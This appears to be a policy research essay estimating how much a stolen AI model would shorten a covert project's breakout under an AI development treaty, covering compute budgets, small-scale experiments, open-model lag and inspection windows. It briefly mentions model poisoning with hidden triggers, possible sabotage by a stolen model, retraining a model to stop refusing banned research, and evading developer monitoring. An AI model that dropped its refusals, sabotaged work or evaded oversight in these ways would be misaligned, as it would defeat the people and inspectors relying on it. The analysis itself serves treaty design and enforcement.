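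The researchers' forecasts differ less than their arguments do. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but a government negotiating a treaty would have to take even his 20% seriously.

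The analogy with mathematics is weaker for a thief than for a leading developer. Checking a finished proof takes little computation, however many attempts failed before it, but checking a new training method uses up experiment compute. A model that produced thousands of plausible methods would be very valuable to a company that could test them all. A thief without the compute to do that would need a model that could tell which few were worth testing, which is closer to the open-ended work that models still do badly.

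### What a thief could expect from today's models

The 10,000-chip project described earlier needed 2.1 years of research and nine and a half months of training. If a stolen model made its methods improve two to three times as fast, which is Cotra's range for Anthropic, the breakout would take 18 to 22 months instead of nearly three years. But the 2.1-year figure is based on the project keeping up with the whole field. If it progressed at only a tenth of the field's pace without AI, its research would take 21 years, or seven to ten and a half years with the same speedup.

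The thief's speedup would probably differ from Anthropic's. Toner and colleagues note that staff at AI companies know their own models well and can choose tasks that suit them. The companies also develop models with AI research in mind. Their agents work with a large private codebase, records of past experiments and staff who can spot a bad result. Stealing the weights would not provide any of these, although a thief might steal the code as well and could use the model to help rebuild some of the tools.

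A weaker team might gain more than Anthropic does from using AI to fill gaps in its skills. Anthropic's researchers were already among the best in the field, so AI mainly saves them time. A small covert project might have no one who can write fast code for an unusual chip, and a stolen model would let it do work it otherwise couldn't. METR's trials don't measure how large this benefit is, because the participants were experienced developers working on their own projects.

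Heavy use of AI also takes a lot of computing. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, the $7,000 a day that OpenAI's heaviest users spend on agents would pay for about 145 chips running all day. Fifty researchers working that way would use about 7,300 of the project's 10,000 chips, leaving 2,700 for experiments. The number may be lower if OpenAI valued the agents' work at the prices it charges customers. But even if the agents needed half as many chips, they would take up more than a third of the project's supply.

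## Whether new training methods can be found and used at small scale

At 40% of peak speed, a covert project with 10,000 H100s could do about 350 training runs a day at 10^21 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. One run of 10^24 FLOP would take three days. The final run in the earlier example, 10^26 FLOP after a tenfold gain in efficiency, would take nine and a half months. The project could run a huge number of small experiments and about a hundred medium-sized ones a year, but it couldn't test the final run at full scale beforehand. A stolen model could design and code as many experiments as the project wanted. But if small experiments can't show which methods will work in a big run, Whitfill and Wu's near-zero elasticity applies, and the extra research labour adds almost nothing.

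### How researchers test a method on small models

Developers rarely try a new idea on a full-sized model first. They train several small models with it and several without it, using a different amount of compute for each, and measure the loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss usually falls along a smooth curve as compute rises:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute and E is the loss that no model can get below. Researchers find A and α by fitting the curve to their results. They then extend the curves for the old and new methods to the size of the planned run and compare them. If the old method needs three times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss, the new method has a gain of 3.

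When both methods have the same α, the gain is nearly the same at every size, so a small test is enough to measure it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers gains that change with size. A method might double efficiency in a small run and multiply it by 1,000 in a large one. It might look worse than the old method at every size the project can test and still be more efficient in the final run. Other gains shrink as runs get larger. Forethought cites research which found that filtering out low-quality training text helps small runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

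*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports, citing Google's Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly, and that developers need larger experiments to pick out the good ones.

### Where past efficiency gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how much past progress depended on scale. Ho and colleagues had estimated that training methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues swapped individual improvements in a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) for older alternatives, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed.

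| Improvement | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD, two rules for updating the weights | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler way of rescaling signals (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Under 1.05 |

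These gains overlap. Undoing four of the improvements together should have made training 3.55 times less efficient, but it made training only 1.33 times less efficient. The total gain was only 7.9-fold, even including the switch to transformers from LSTMs, the leading design before them. Adding other papers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up text, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, raised the total to 76-fold, which is still about 290 times too small.

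Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and got an α of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. This small difference means that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training budget they use for 2023, switching from an LSTM to an early transformer gives a gain of 352 times. A better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else they tested multiplies it by another 2.6.

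The total gain is a factor of about 3,360, and the two changes that depend on size account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain from the same decade of research is a factor of only about 20. Chinchilla scaling would have been especially easy to miss in small tests because, by the paper's formula, its gain is a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and about 18 at 10^24.

The 3,360 is rough because it comes from extending the curves more than 100,000-fold beyond the experiments. If the gap between the two values of α were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The study also included no experiments on training data, and Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of the progress. But the two size-dependent changes produced most of the measured gain in every version of the calculation.

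A covert project would start with the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, since both are public, but past progress is a poor guide to how fast it could improve on them. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every seven months from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At the slower rate, a tenfold gain takes 3.6 years instead of 2.1, and the 10,000-chip breakout takes about 4.4 years instead of a little under three. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers, and the project might not find a comparable improvement.

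Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which, once methods have improved beyond what the available compute can use, further improvements don't help. In that case, a thief's AI researchers could make a huge advance that would be useless until the thief got more chips. On the other hand, Forethought points out that each increase in scale brings a new set of methods within reach, and that today's set might be richer than earlier ones.

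### What AI systems have found on small models

Most public tests of AI-run training research use very small models, because an agent can then repeat an experiment hundreds of times. A popular test is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. In an April review, METR (2026) counted 77 records since May 2024, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds. Four were credited to a person and an AI agent together. METR rated the agents' ideas as shallow to moderate, but recent human records looked similar. *Aster* (2026) describes one of the four, in which an AI system cut a record of 96.8 seconds by 1.6 seconds, mainly by improving how the chips load data from memory.

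Agents have since worked with less help. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, left one running for two days on a small language model, and it found 20 improvements in 700 experiments, according to Fortune (2026). The improvements also cut the training time of a model twice as deep from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to Latent Space. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes, runs and checks its own experiments. The system achieved a 1.3-fold speedup on one small language model and cut the speedrun time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to the AI Engineer conference (2026).

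The largest public experiments come from Prime Intellect, an AI company, which used a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Its paper *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents did about 10,000 runs in two weeks and beat the human baseline. The agents drew heavily on ideas people were posting at the time, and staff intervened about 100 times. When the rules allowed only new ideas, the agents couldn't improve on the baseline.

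Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, tested 18 models without internet access. The best, Claude Fable 5, closed 82% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record. The table also includes *AlphaLab* (2026), in which agents wrote faster code for GPUs.

| Task | Computing used | Gain | Result at larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's language model | Two days, 700 experiments | 20 improvements | 11% less training time on a model twice as deep |
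| Speedrun steps, May | 14,000 H200-hours | 2,930 steps, against 2,990 by people | None reported |
| Speedrun steps, August | About 1,700 H200-hours for the best run | From 3,290 steps to 2,726, against 2,600 by people | None reported |
| GPU code | Four H100s for 12 to 48 hours | 4.4 times as fast on average as a standard compiler's code | None reported |

A covert project could easily supply the computing power for this kind of work. The 14,000 chip-hours from May would take 10,000 chips less than an hour and a half. But the gains are far below tenfold. If Karpathy's 11% carried over to the project's final run, it would save about a month.

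None of the August runs produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect isn't convinced that the winning recipes would scale. The models mostly found the same ideas, and the best models did better because they ran their experiments more carefully, repeating borderline tests and retrying failed ideas when the recipe changed. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. A project with few chips would benefit a lot from an AI researcher that wastes fewer runs, even if it produces no original ideas.

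Agents also seem to run out of cheap improvements. In July, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement on the speedrun takes about $2,500 of human labour. METR spent more than $10,000 on its agents and estimated that they were better value than people only for budgets of up to $3,000, and perhaps not at all. A covert project that couldn't hire people might have to use agents even when they cost more.

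The speedrun has produced at least one method that matters at large scale. Competitors invented Muon, a rule for updating a model's weights, and developers later used it to train two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But the contest couldn't have shown that Muon would work at that scale, so somebody with a large cluster had to try it. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, an analysis of the records by a co-author of the study on past gains, says that the contest doesn't capture effects that depend on scale.

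### Chip code, post-training and new architectures

Better chip code takes the fewest large training runs to develop, because a developer can check in minutes, without training a model, that a new program does the same calculation faster. But some improvements need many chips for a short time. The work behind ZeRO, a way of spreading training across chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s. The gains are also limited. A project that already gets 40% of its chips' peak speed can become at most 2.5 times faster unless it changes the calculation itself, for instance by using less precise numbers. AlphaLab's 4.4-fold speedup was for separate pieces of code, and a whole training run would gain less.

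Post-training is more promising for a thief. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models cost more to run. The 10,000-chip project was looking for a gain of that size. A run at MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would take the project only seven hours. AI agents can do some of this research too. In *Athanor* (2026), four Claude agents, each with eight GPUs, worked as a team to improve a 4-billion-parameter model at six skills without research advice from people.

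Forethought thinks post-training probably depends on scale as well, though it has no conclusive evidence. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, so a model that never gets any right can't learn much from it, and small models stop improving sooner than large ones. But a thief could try new post-training methods directly on the stolen model instead of on small ones, since the stolen model has already been through the part of training that takes the most compute. This is probably the best use of a small cluster as long as post-training continues to need little compute, though developers have been using more and more for it.

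New architectures are the hardest to judge from small runs. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent tested about 100 ideas for image-recognition models. Its design was strong on small benchmarks, but on ImageNet-1K, a much larger image dataset, it was usable but no longer competitive with the best. The gain from a new architecture can also be underestimated. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts models as a gain of at most 2x, while Forethought cites one study that found 7x at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20x at 10^20. Both studies found that the gain keeps growing with compute.

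### Half of the methods needed no more than eight H100s

The best evidence that small experiments are enough is Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining methods used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training run, and about half with no more than eight H100s. A quarter used negligible compute.

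The transformer was invented on one machine with eight chips, though its advantage grows enormously with scale. All the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and eight H100s could repeat them in three and a half hours. Gundlach and colleagues measured the growth in the transformer's advantage without a large cluster; their final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017. A careful project might therefore spot a method that scales well by testing it at several small sizes and comparing how quickly it and existing methods improve with scale.

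The best reply to Barnett is that the estimates cover only methods that succeeded. They leave out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each method, and most of the later tests showing that it still worked in large models. Researchers around the world published many ideas, and developers with large clusters found out which ones worked at scale. A covert project would have to find that out itself. Comparing the slopes of scaling curves helps, but Gundlach and colleagues already knew that transformers have an advantage at scale, and their estimates of its size still varied more than seventyfold.

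This reply is strong if the project is a tiny group but fairly weak if it is a state with a hidden data centre. Suppose a stolen model comes up with 1,000 methods that look good in tiny tests. A project with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to test them all at 10^24 FLOP, but it could test them at 10^22 FLOP in a month, then spend five months testing the best 50 at 10^24. It would still have to extrapolate a hundredfold to the final run, which is risky but much less so than extrapolating a millionfold. A group with 16 H100s would need 49 years for the 10^22 FLOP tests alone.

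Small clusters may also become less useful. Barnett found that the computing used to develop new methods, excluding methods that used a negligible amount, was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical new method in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Part of the growth may just reflect how much computing researchers had, and Barnett expects they would use less if they had to.

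### Restricting research as well as chips

Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow the search for better methods dramatically, which supports MIRI's decision to restrict research too. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that better algorithms reduce the size of the cluster needed to develop dangerous AI. Suppose a dangerous training run needed 100,000 chips for a year. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the same run would need only about 400 chips after five years. If efficiency doubled every 13 months instead, it would need about 4,000. The team thinks a state with little compute would take many years to make up for its shortage of chips with better algorithms. To slow such a state further, members of the agreement would forbid their citizens and companies from funding, teaching, publishing or otherwise helping banned research anywhere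 in the world.

Forethought thinks the case for banning research is weaker if a treaty holds the size of training runs fixed, because much of the threefold progress came from larger runs. Under Plan A, however, training runs would grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035, making methods that depend on scale increasingly hard to miss. Forethought gives the example that if nobody had discovered the transformer, even a badly built one would by now be so much better than an LSTM that somebody would notice. Even if such a method leaked, a covert project would gain less from it, because its training runs would be smaller.

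Scher, who also led the work on MIRI's draft, lists 28 ways to enforce limits on research but doesn't settle which research to ban. For example, inspectors could use AI to review declared developers' code, or station auditors in the developers' offices, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978. They could also check the code for every large training run on monitored chips, so a project that had secretly found a better method in small experiments couldn't use it on a large declared cluster without revealing it. The project could still use the method in a hidden data centre, though, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

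Small experiments are almost impossible to find. Scher calls a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable", so inspectors have to look for the researchers instead. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work, and governments could interview them, reward whistleblowers and offer asylum to their families. Scher guesses that a ban with criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level.

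These measures are much less effective against a stolen model that can do the research, because the violator needs only compute. Scher therefore also suggests preventing developers from building such models, perhaps by limiting code to 5% of the models' training data, and keeping existing ones from spreading. Inspectors could check people's requests to AI models for banned research, but running a model takes so few chips that they would have to monitor nearly every cluster in the world.

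## What a thief gains beyond open models, and how it would divide its chips

A covert project could get a model that does AI research without stealing one. It could download an open-weight model, train its own model on a stronger model's outputs, or pay to use a permitted model under the developer's monitoring. Theft helps only to the extent that the stolen model is better than these alternatives or easier to use in secret.

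### How far behind open models are

The best open model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score on an index of benchmarks 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Raschka compares only publicly available models and notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier in private. A stolen unreleased model would have a longer lead over open models.

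Open models lag further behind on private tests, which developers can't train for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put them four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, probably the best open model when it came out in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on graduate-level science questions, against 93% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but only 42% against 80% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language.

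Open models also seem to be further behind on longer tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found GLM-5.2 four months behind on narrow cybersecurity tasks and seven months behind on longer ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on task length to estimate a lag of 4.4 months, which means closed models can do tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can.

AI research involves long tasks and private code, so a lag of six to ten months is probably a better guess than three. None of these tests measures how much a model speeds up research, but we can roughly convert the lag into a difference in speed using Kokotajlo's forecast, in which the extra speed that AI gives to coding doubles every five months.

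| Open model's lag | Its coding speedup when the best model's is 2 | Its coding speedup when the best model's is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 13.5 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 9.3 |
| 9 months | 1.3 | 6.5 |

A speedup of 20 instead of 9.3 would make little difference in the ten-day research cycle described earlier, because experiments take six of those days. If the speedup applied to all the labour, the open model would make progress 1.56 times as fast and the stolen one 1.61 times. To be much more useful than the open model, the stolen one would have to offer something other than speed, such as better ideas or fewer mistakes.

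A treaty would also affect whether open models could catch up. They stay only a few months behind because their developers keep training new ones. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above MIRI's proposed limit. Under that limit, open developers would have trouble catching up, so a covert project couldn't count on waiting for them. Under a higher limit, they could probably match the best permitted model within a year or so, unless the treaty banned publishing weights. Once they had, stealing that model would give the project no extra ability.

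### Distilled copies and monitored models

Distillation may be one reason open models are so close. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

Training on that many exchanges would take little compute. If each has 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the copy uses 200 billion parameters for each token, training on all of them once would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. A project with 10,000 H100s could do that in a few hours. Getting the exchanges is harder, because the developer can see them and close the accounts.

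A distilled copy might also lack the skills the project needs most. *AI breakout time*, the proposal to set a treaty's ceiling by breakout time, puts distilled models one or two generations behind the leaders. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at cyber exploits. A copy can learn only from the outputs its makers collect, so if a treaty required permitted models to refuse banned AI research, a project would have trouble collecting good examples of that research. It could, however, retrain a stolen model to stop refusing.

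A project that pays for a permitted model gets the model's full ability, but the developer can see the work. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Andrew Lohn's April 2026 testimony to a US congressional commission, describes a Chinese attacker who combined about twenty AI models to attack real victims. The operation became known because the attacker used Anthropic's models, though monitoring exposed it only after the attacks had begun. A covert project doing research for years would give monitors many more chances to detect it.

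Access to the strongest models may not be for sale. When Lohn testified, Anthropic hadn't released Mythos to the public, and Lohn said China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. A treaty might well restrict access to the strongest permitted models in the same way.

Unmonitored use may therefore be the most important thing a thief gains. An open model is just as private, since, as CAISI notes, anyone running it on their own chips can get around its safeguards. But only a stolen model gives a project both privacy and the best permitted abilities.

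A government that stole a rival's model might not fully trust it, and checking whether it might sabotage the research would take time and chips. Lohn cites research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, and says that leaked Anthropic code included a routine for poisoning models that try to copy Anthropic's product.

### What the weights leave out

A thief that steals only the weights has a finished model but not everything it needs to make the next one. It lacks the training data and the practice problems that developers use in post-training, as well as the private code, experiment records and experienced staff mentioned earlier. The weights do reveal some of the methods used to make them, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026).

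Users of open models also lack most of this. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. People can still retrain these models for new purposes, so a missing recipe wouldn't stop a thief from improving a stolen model. It would matter more if the thief wanted to train a larger model from scratch.

Lohn compares the problem to building the lithography machines that make advanced chips. Even with stolen designs, building one is difficult, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that exists mostly in engineers' heads. But companies are now writing down much of their staff's knowledge so that AI agents can use it. A spy who breaks into a developer's network to steal the weights may find far more of this knowledge there than they would have a few years ago.

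In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that protecting the methods was more urgent than protecting the weights. American developers had stopped publishing their best methods, and he expected having these methods to be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more computing power. If the companies kept them secret, he expected the United States to be years ahead and open models to fall much further behind.

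American developers' secrets have not put them years ahead of open models. The secrets may have leaked, as Aschenbrenner feared they would, or other developers may have found similar methods themselves or made up the difference by distillation.

Aschenbrenner made an exception for the weights of an AI that could do AI research. Their theft just before an intelligence explosion was the scenario that worried him most. Such a model could rediscover much of the missing recipe. But it would still have to test its ideas, and he was thinking of a Chinese state with huge data centres, not a hidden project.

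Stolen methods could help a small project more than a stolen model. The project with 10,000 chips needed methods ten times as efficient, which is the low end of Aschenbrenner's range. If it could steal them, only the nine-and-a-half-month training run would remain, whereas a breakout with one of today's models would take 18 to 22 months at best. But someone must discover the methods before they can be stolen, and a treaty that restricted research would leave fewer to steal.

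The methods may also be easier to steal than the weights, which can stay on a few guarded servers. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even the least capable attackers had a good chance of getting the methods through people.

### A budget for 500,000 chips

The covert project in the AI Futures Project's scenario has 500,000 H100e. Suppose it steals a model and uses half of its chips to run copies of it as AI researchers and the other half for their experiments. The other assumptions are also illustrative:

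- Each chip does 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 30% of its peak.
- The model uses 200 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, so a token takes 4 × 10^11 FLOP.
- Each copy produces 50 tokens a second.

A copy then needs 2 × 10^13 operations a second, so one chip can run 15 copies, and 250,000 chips can run 3.75 million. Together, the copies would produce about 16 trillion tokens a day. According to figures in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI was processing around 20 trillion tokens a day for its API customers in March 2026. A project could hardly buy that much AI labour without the seller noticing.

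The 3.75 million is an idealised upper figure, because the chips also need enough memory to hold the model and each copy's work in progress. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s.

If the model's file were two terabytes, a group of 50 H100s would have two terabytes of memory left for the copies' work. At ten gigabytes per copy, the group could run 200 copies instead of 750. The whole project would still have a million AI researchers, down from 3.75 million.

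The half of the chips used for experiments would supply about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP a year. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A year of experiments could therefore use nearly five times as much computing as that run, or about 400 times as much as Kimi K2.5's. Leading companies may have done larger runs in 2026 without disclosing them.

The project would have a lot of computing power for research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, about half of it for research and training. The project would have no customers to serve, and its 500,000 chips would equal more than half of OpenAI's share for research and training. But one Microsoft data centre could already do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size a month in late 2025, according to Lee's *Today's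 largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025). The half of the project's chips used for experiments could do about nine a month.

If the thief divided the half of its chips used for experiments among 3.75 million copies of the model working as researchers, each copy would get one-fifteenth of a chip. Each could repeat the 86-second NanoGPT speedrun about eight times a day, but one training run of GPT-2's size would use 19 months of its share. With a million copies, that run would use about five months of a copy's share.

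People at leading companies have far more chips. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* recounts its author's joke that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100 equivalents, a figure that shocked researchers at Moonshot. At 3,000 per person, the project's 250,000 experiment chips would be enough for 83 people.

### Longer thinking and the final training run

An even split makes sense only if an experiment uses about as much computing as the thinking behind it. In eight hours, a copy of the model produces 1.44 million tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^17 FLOP. A training run the size of GPT-2's takes about 1,700 times as much. If every experiment were that size and needed eight hours of thought, the project could keep all its other chips busy with only 4,300 copies, running on about 290 chips.

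The split changes if the model thinks for longer about each experiment. The table shows how many of the 500,000 chips would run AI researchers if the project did as many experiments as it could with the given amount of thought for each. Several copies of the model could share the 800 hours of thought.

| Size of each experiment | Chips for AI researchers, 8 hours' thought | Chips for AI researchers, 800 hours' thought |
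|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 183,000 | 491,000 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 290 | 27,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | Under 1 | 29 |

When experiments are tiny and the model thinks for a long time, nearly all the chips go to running the model, and AI labour is the scarce resource. Research on chip code could be like this, because testing a program takes little computing. But when the experiments involve models the size of GPT-2, even a hundred times more thinking takes only about 5% of the chips. Many training methods need tests at least that large, and some much larger, so the project would usually want most of its chips for experiments.

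The AI Futures Project's earlier forecast has a similar balance, with a leading company able to run about a million superintelligent AIs on 6% of its computing power in late 2027, mostly on chips specialised for running models. If the covert project used 6% of its ordinary chips to run AIs, it would have 450,000 copies under the ideal assumptions, with about one chip per copy left for experiments. Its experiments would get 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP a year, almost twice as much as with an even split.

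A final training run would need some of the same chips as the AI researchers and their experiments. At 30% of peak speed instead of the 40% used earlier, a run of 10^27 FLOP on all 500,000 chips would take 11 weeks, and one of 10^28 would take just over two years. During that time, the project would have no AI researchers and no experiments. If it used only half of its chips for the run, it could continue some research, but 10^27 FLOP would take five months and 10^28 would take more than four years.

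For the larger run, the project would do better to improve its methods before it starts training. If it spent a year making them three times as efficient, the run would then take a little over eight months, and the project would finish almost five months sooner than if it had started training on the first day. The whole field has historically improved about threefold a year, so a hidden project might not match that pace. But if a stolen model could help it come close, most of the chips would at first be more useful for experiments than for training.

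The project would therefore probably run short of compute for experiments first, well before it ran short of AI labour. Next it would run short of chips for the final training run, if the forbidden capability took 10^28 FLOP or more even with better methods. A smaller project would have just as little experiment compute per copy of the model, and could run fewer large experiments in total. If it split 10,000 chips evenly between AI researchers and experiments, it could run up to 75,000 researchers, but its experiments would get less than 5 × 10^25 FLOP a year.

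A project could run as many copies of an open model as of a stolen model of similar size, and experiments would become the bottleneck just as soon. Stealing a better model would help mainly by letting the project choose better experiments. Suppose one in twenty of the open model's experiments leads to a useful improvement, and one in ten of the stolen model's does. The theft would then double the project's progress with the same chips. If both models chose experiments equally well, the project would gain very little from the theft.

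## How breakout time compares with the time needed to detect and respond

Suppose a stolen model doubles a covert project's speed. A breakout that would have taken 20 years now takes 10, which still fails if inspectors usually find such projects within five. A breakout that would have taken one year now takes six months, and in that time the other parties have to notice the project, agree on what they have found and respond. The theft defeats the agreement only if it makes this response window too short for them to do all three.

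In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works out how long the window would be if two rival countries paused AI development, and how long both would want the pause to last.

### A leader, a follower and a pause

Gan measures AI capability on a scale, F, that runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. The leading country progresses along it at a rate of

dF/dt = b × 10^F × (C/C₀)^e

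Here dF/dt is progress per month, C is the country's research compute, C₀ is the starting amount, and b is the starting speed, about 0.0123 a month. The factor 10^F is research productivity, so research with TED-AI is ten times as fast as with an Automated Coder on the same chips. Gan sets the exponent e at 0.5, so a country needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast.

The leader's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the leader gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. The leader takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and three more to reach 1.

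The follower starts six months behind the leader. It does about as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute, and the leader's methods also reach it through diffusion. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. It accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first, but contributes less as the gap narrows. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

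If both countries stop improving their AI but keep building data centres, neither gets ahead. Each month, though, the follower has more chips to cheat with.

| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up if it cheats | Time for a follower with the leader's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.2 months |

Inspectors who compared only the two countries' best models would see no change after two years, even though the response window had halved.

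### How long both countries would pay for inspections

A shorter window requires more inspections, and Gan asks when they would cost more than the agreement is worth. In the main example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both countries comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 if both race, which happens if the other catches it in time. Cheating has no higher expected payoff than complying if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%.

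With a 12-month window, inspectors can provide that chance even if they take an average of 31 months to find a secret programme. With a shorter window they have to work faster, which costs more. Under Gan's assumed costs, the inspections are worth paying for only while the window is at least 6.9 months. The window falls below this length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the countries would rather race than pay for enough inspections.

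Halving the cost of inspections extends the date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If a country needs two months to respond after discovering a breach, the date is earlier, at month 10.9.

All of these dates are illustrative. Gan writes that the values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence, and the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgements from the AI Futures Project. When Gan uses that group's much higher estimates of catastrophic risk, the countries can sustain an agreement only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable, because it depends only on compute continuing to grow while capability stands still.

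A 32% chance of detection is also a low standard. It makes cheating not worth the risk in Gan's example, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Nuclear inspectors aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). To reach 90% within a 12-month window, Gan's inspectors would have to find secret programmes in about five months on average, which would cost more than three times what either country would pay.

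### If the follower steals the leader's model

Gan doesn't model theft. A follower that stole the leader's best model would catch up immediately, so the 12 months would fall to zero, but it would still have to get from the stolen model to the forbidden capability. The estimates below use Gan's progress equation to calculate roughly how long that would take. They are new calculations, not Gan's results.

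The thief's research compute remains fixed at one-thirtieth of the leader's initial amount, close to the AI Futures Project's ratio for a covert project. The thief steals a model at level F and tries to reach TED-AI while everyone else stays at F.

With an exponent of 0.5, having a thirtieth of the compute makes research 5.5 times slower, since 5.5 is the square root of 30. The thief's starting speed is therefore 0.0123 divided by 5.5, or about 0.00225 a month, multiplied by 10^F for the quality of its model. The thief speeds up as its AI improves. Integrating over the remaining distance gives

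months to TED-AI = (10^(−F) − 0.1) / (2.303 × 0.00225)

where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10. For a model stolen at F = 0.5, the top of the fraction is 0.316 − 0.1 = 0.216 and the bottom is 0.00518, so the breakout takes about 42 months. It takes 173 months from F = 0 and 11 months from F = 0.8.

These times depend heavily on the exponent. The table gives the thief's breakout time for each exponent, with b refitted so that the leader still takes 18 months at full speed.

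| Exponent | Slowdown from having a thirtieth of the compute | Months from F = 0 | Months from F = 0.5 | Months from F = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.3 times | 55 | 13 | 4 |
| 0.5 (Gan) | 5.5 times | 173 | 42 | 11 |
| 0.7 | 11 times | 440 | 106 | 29 |
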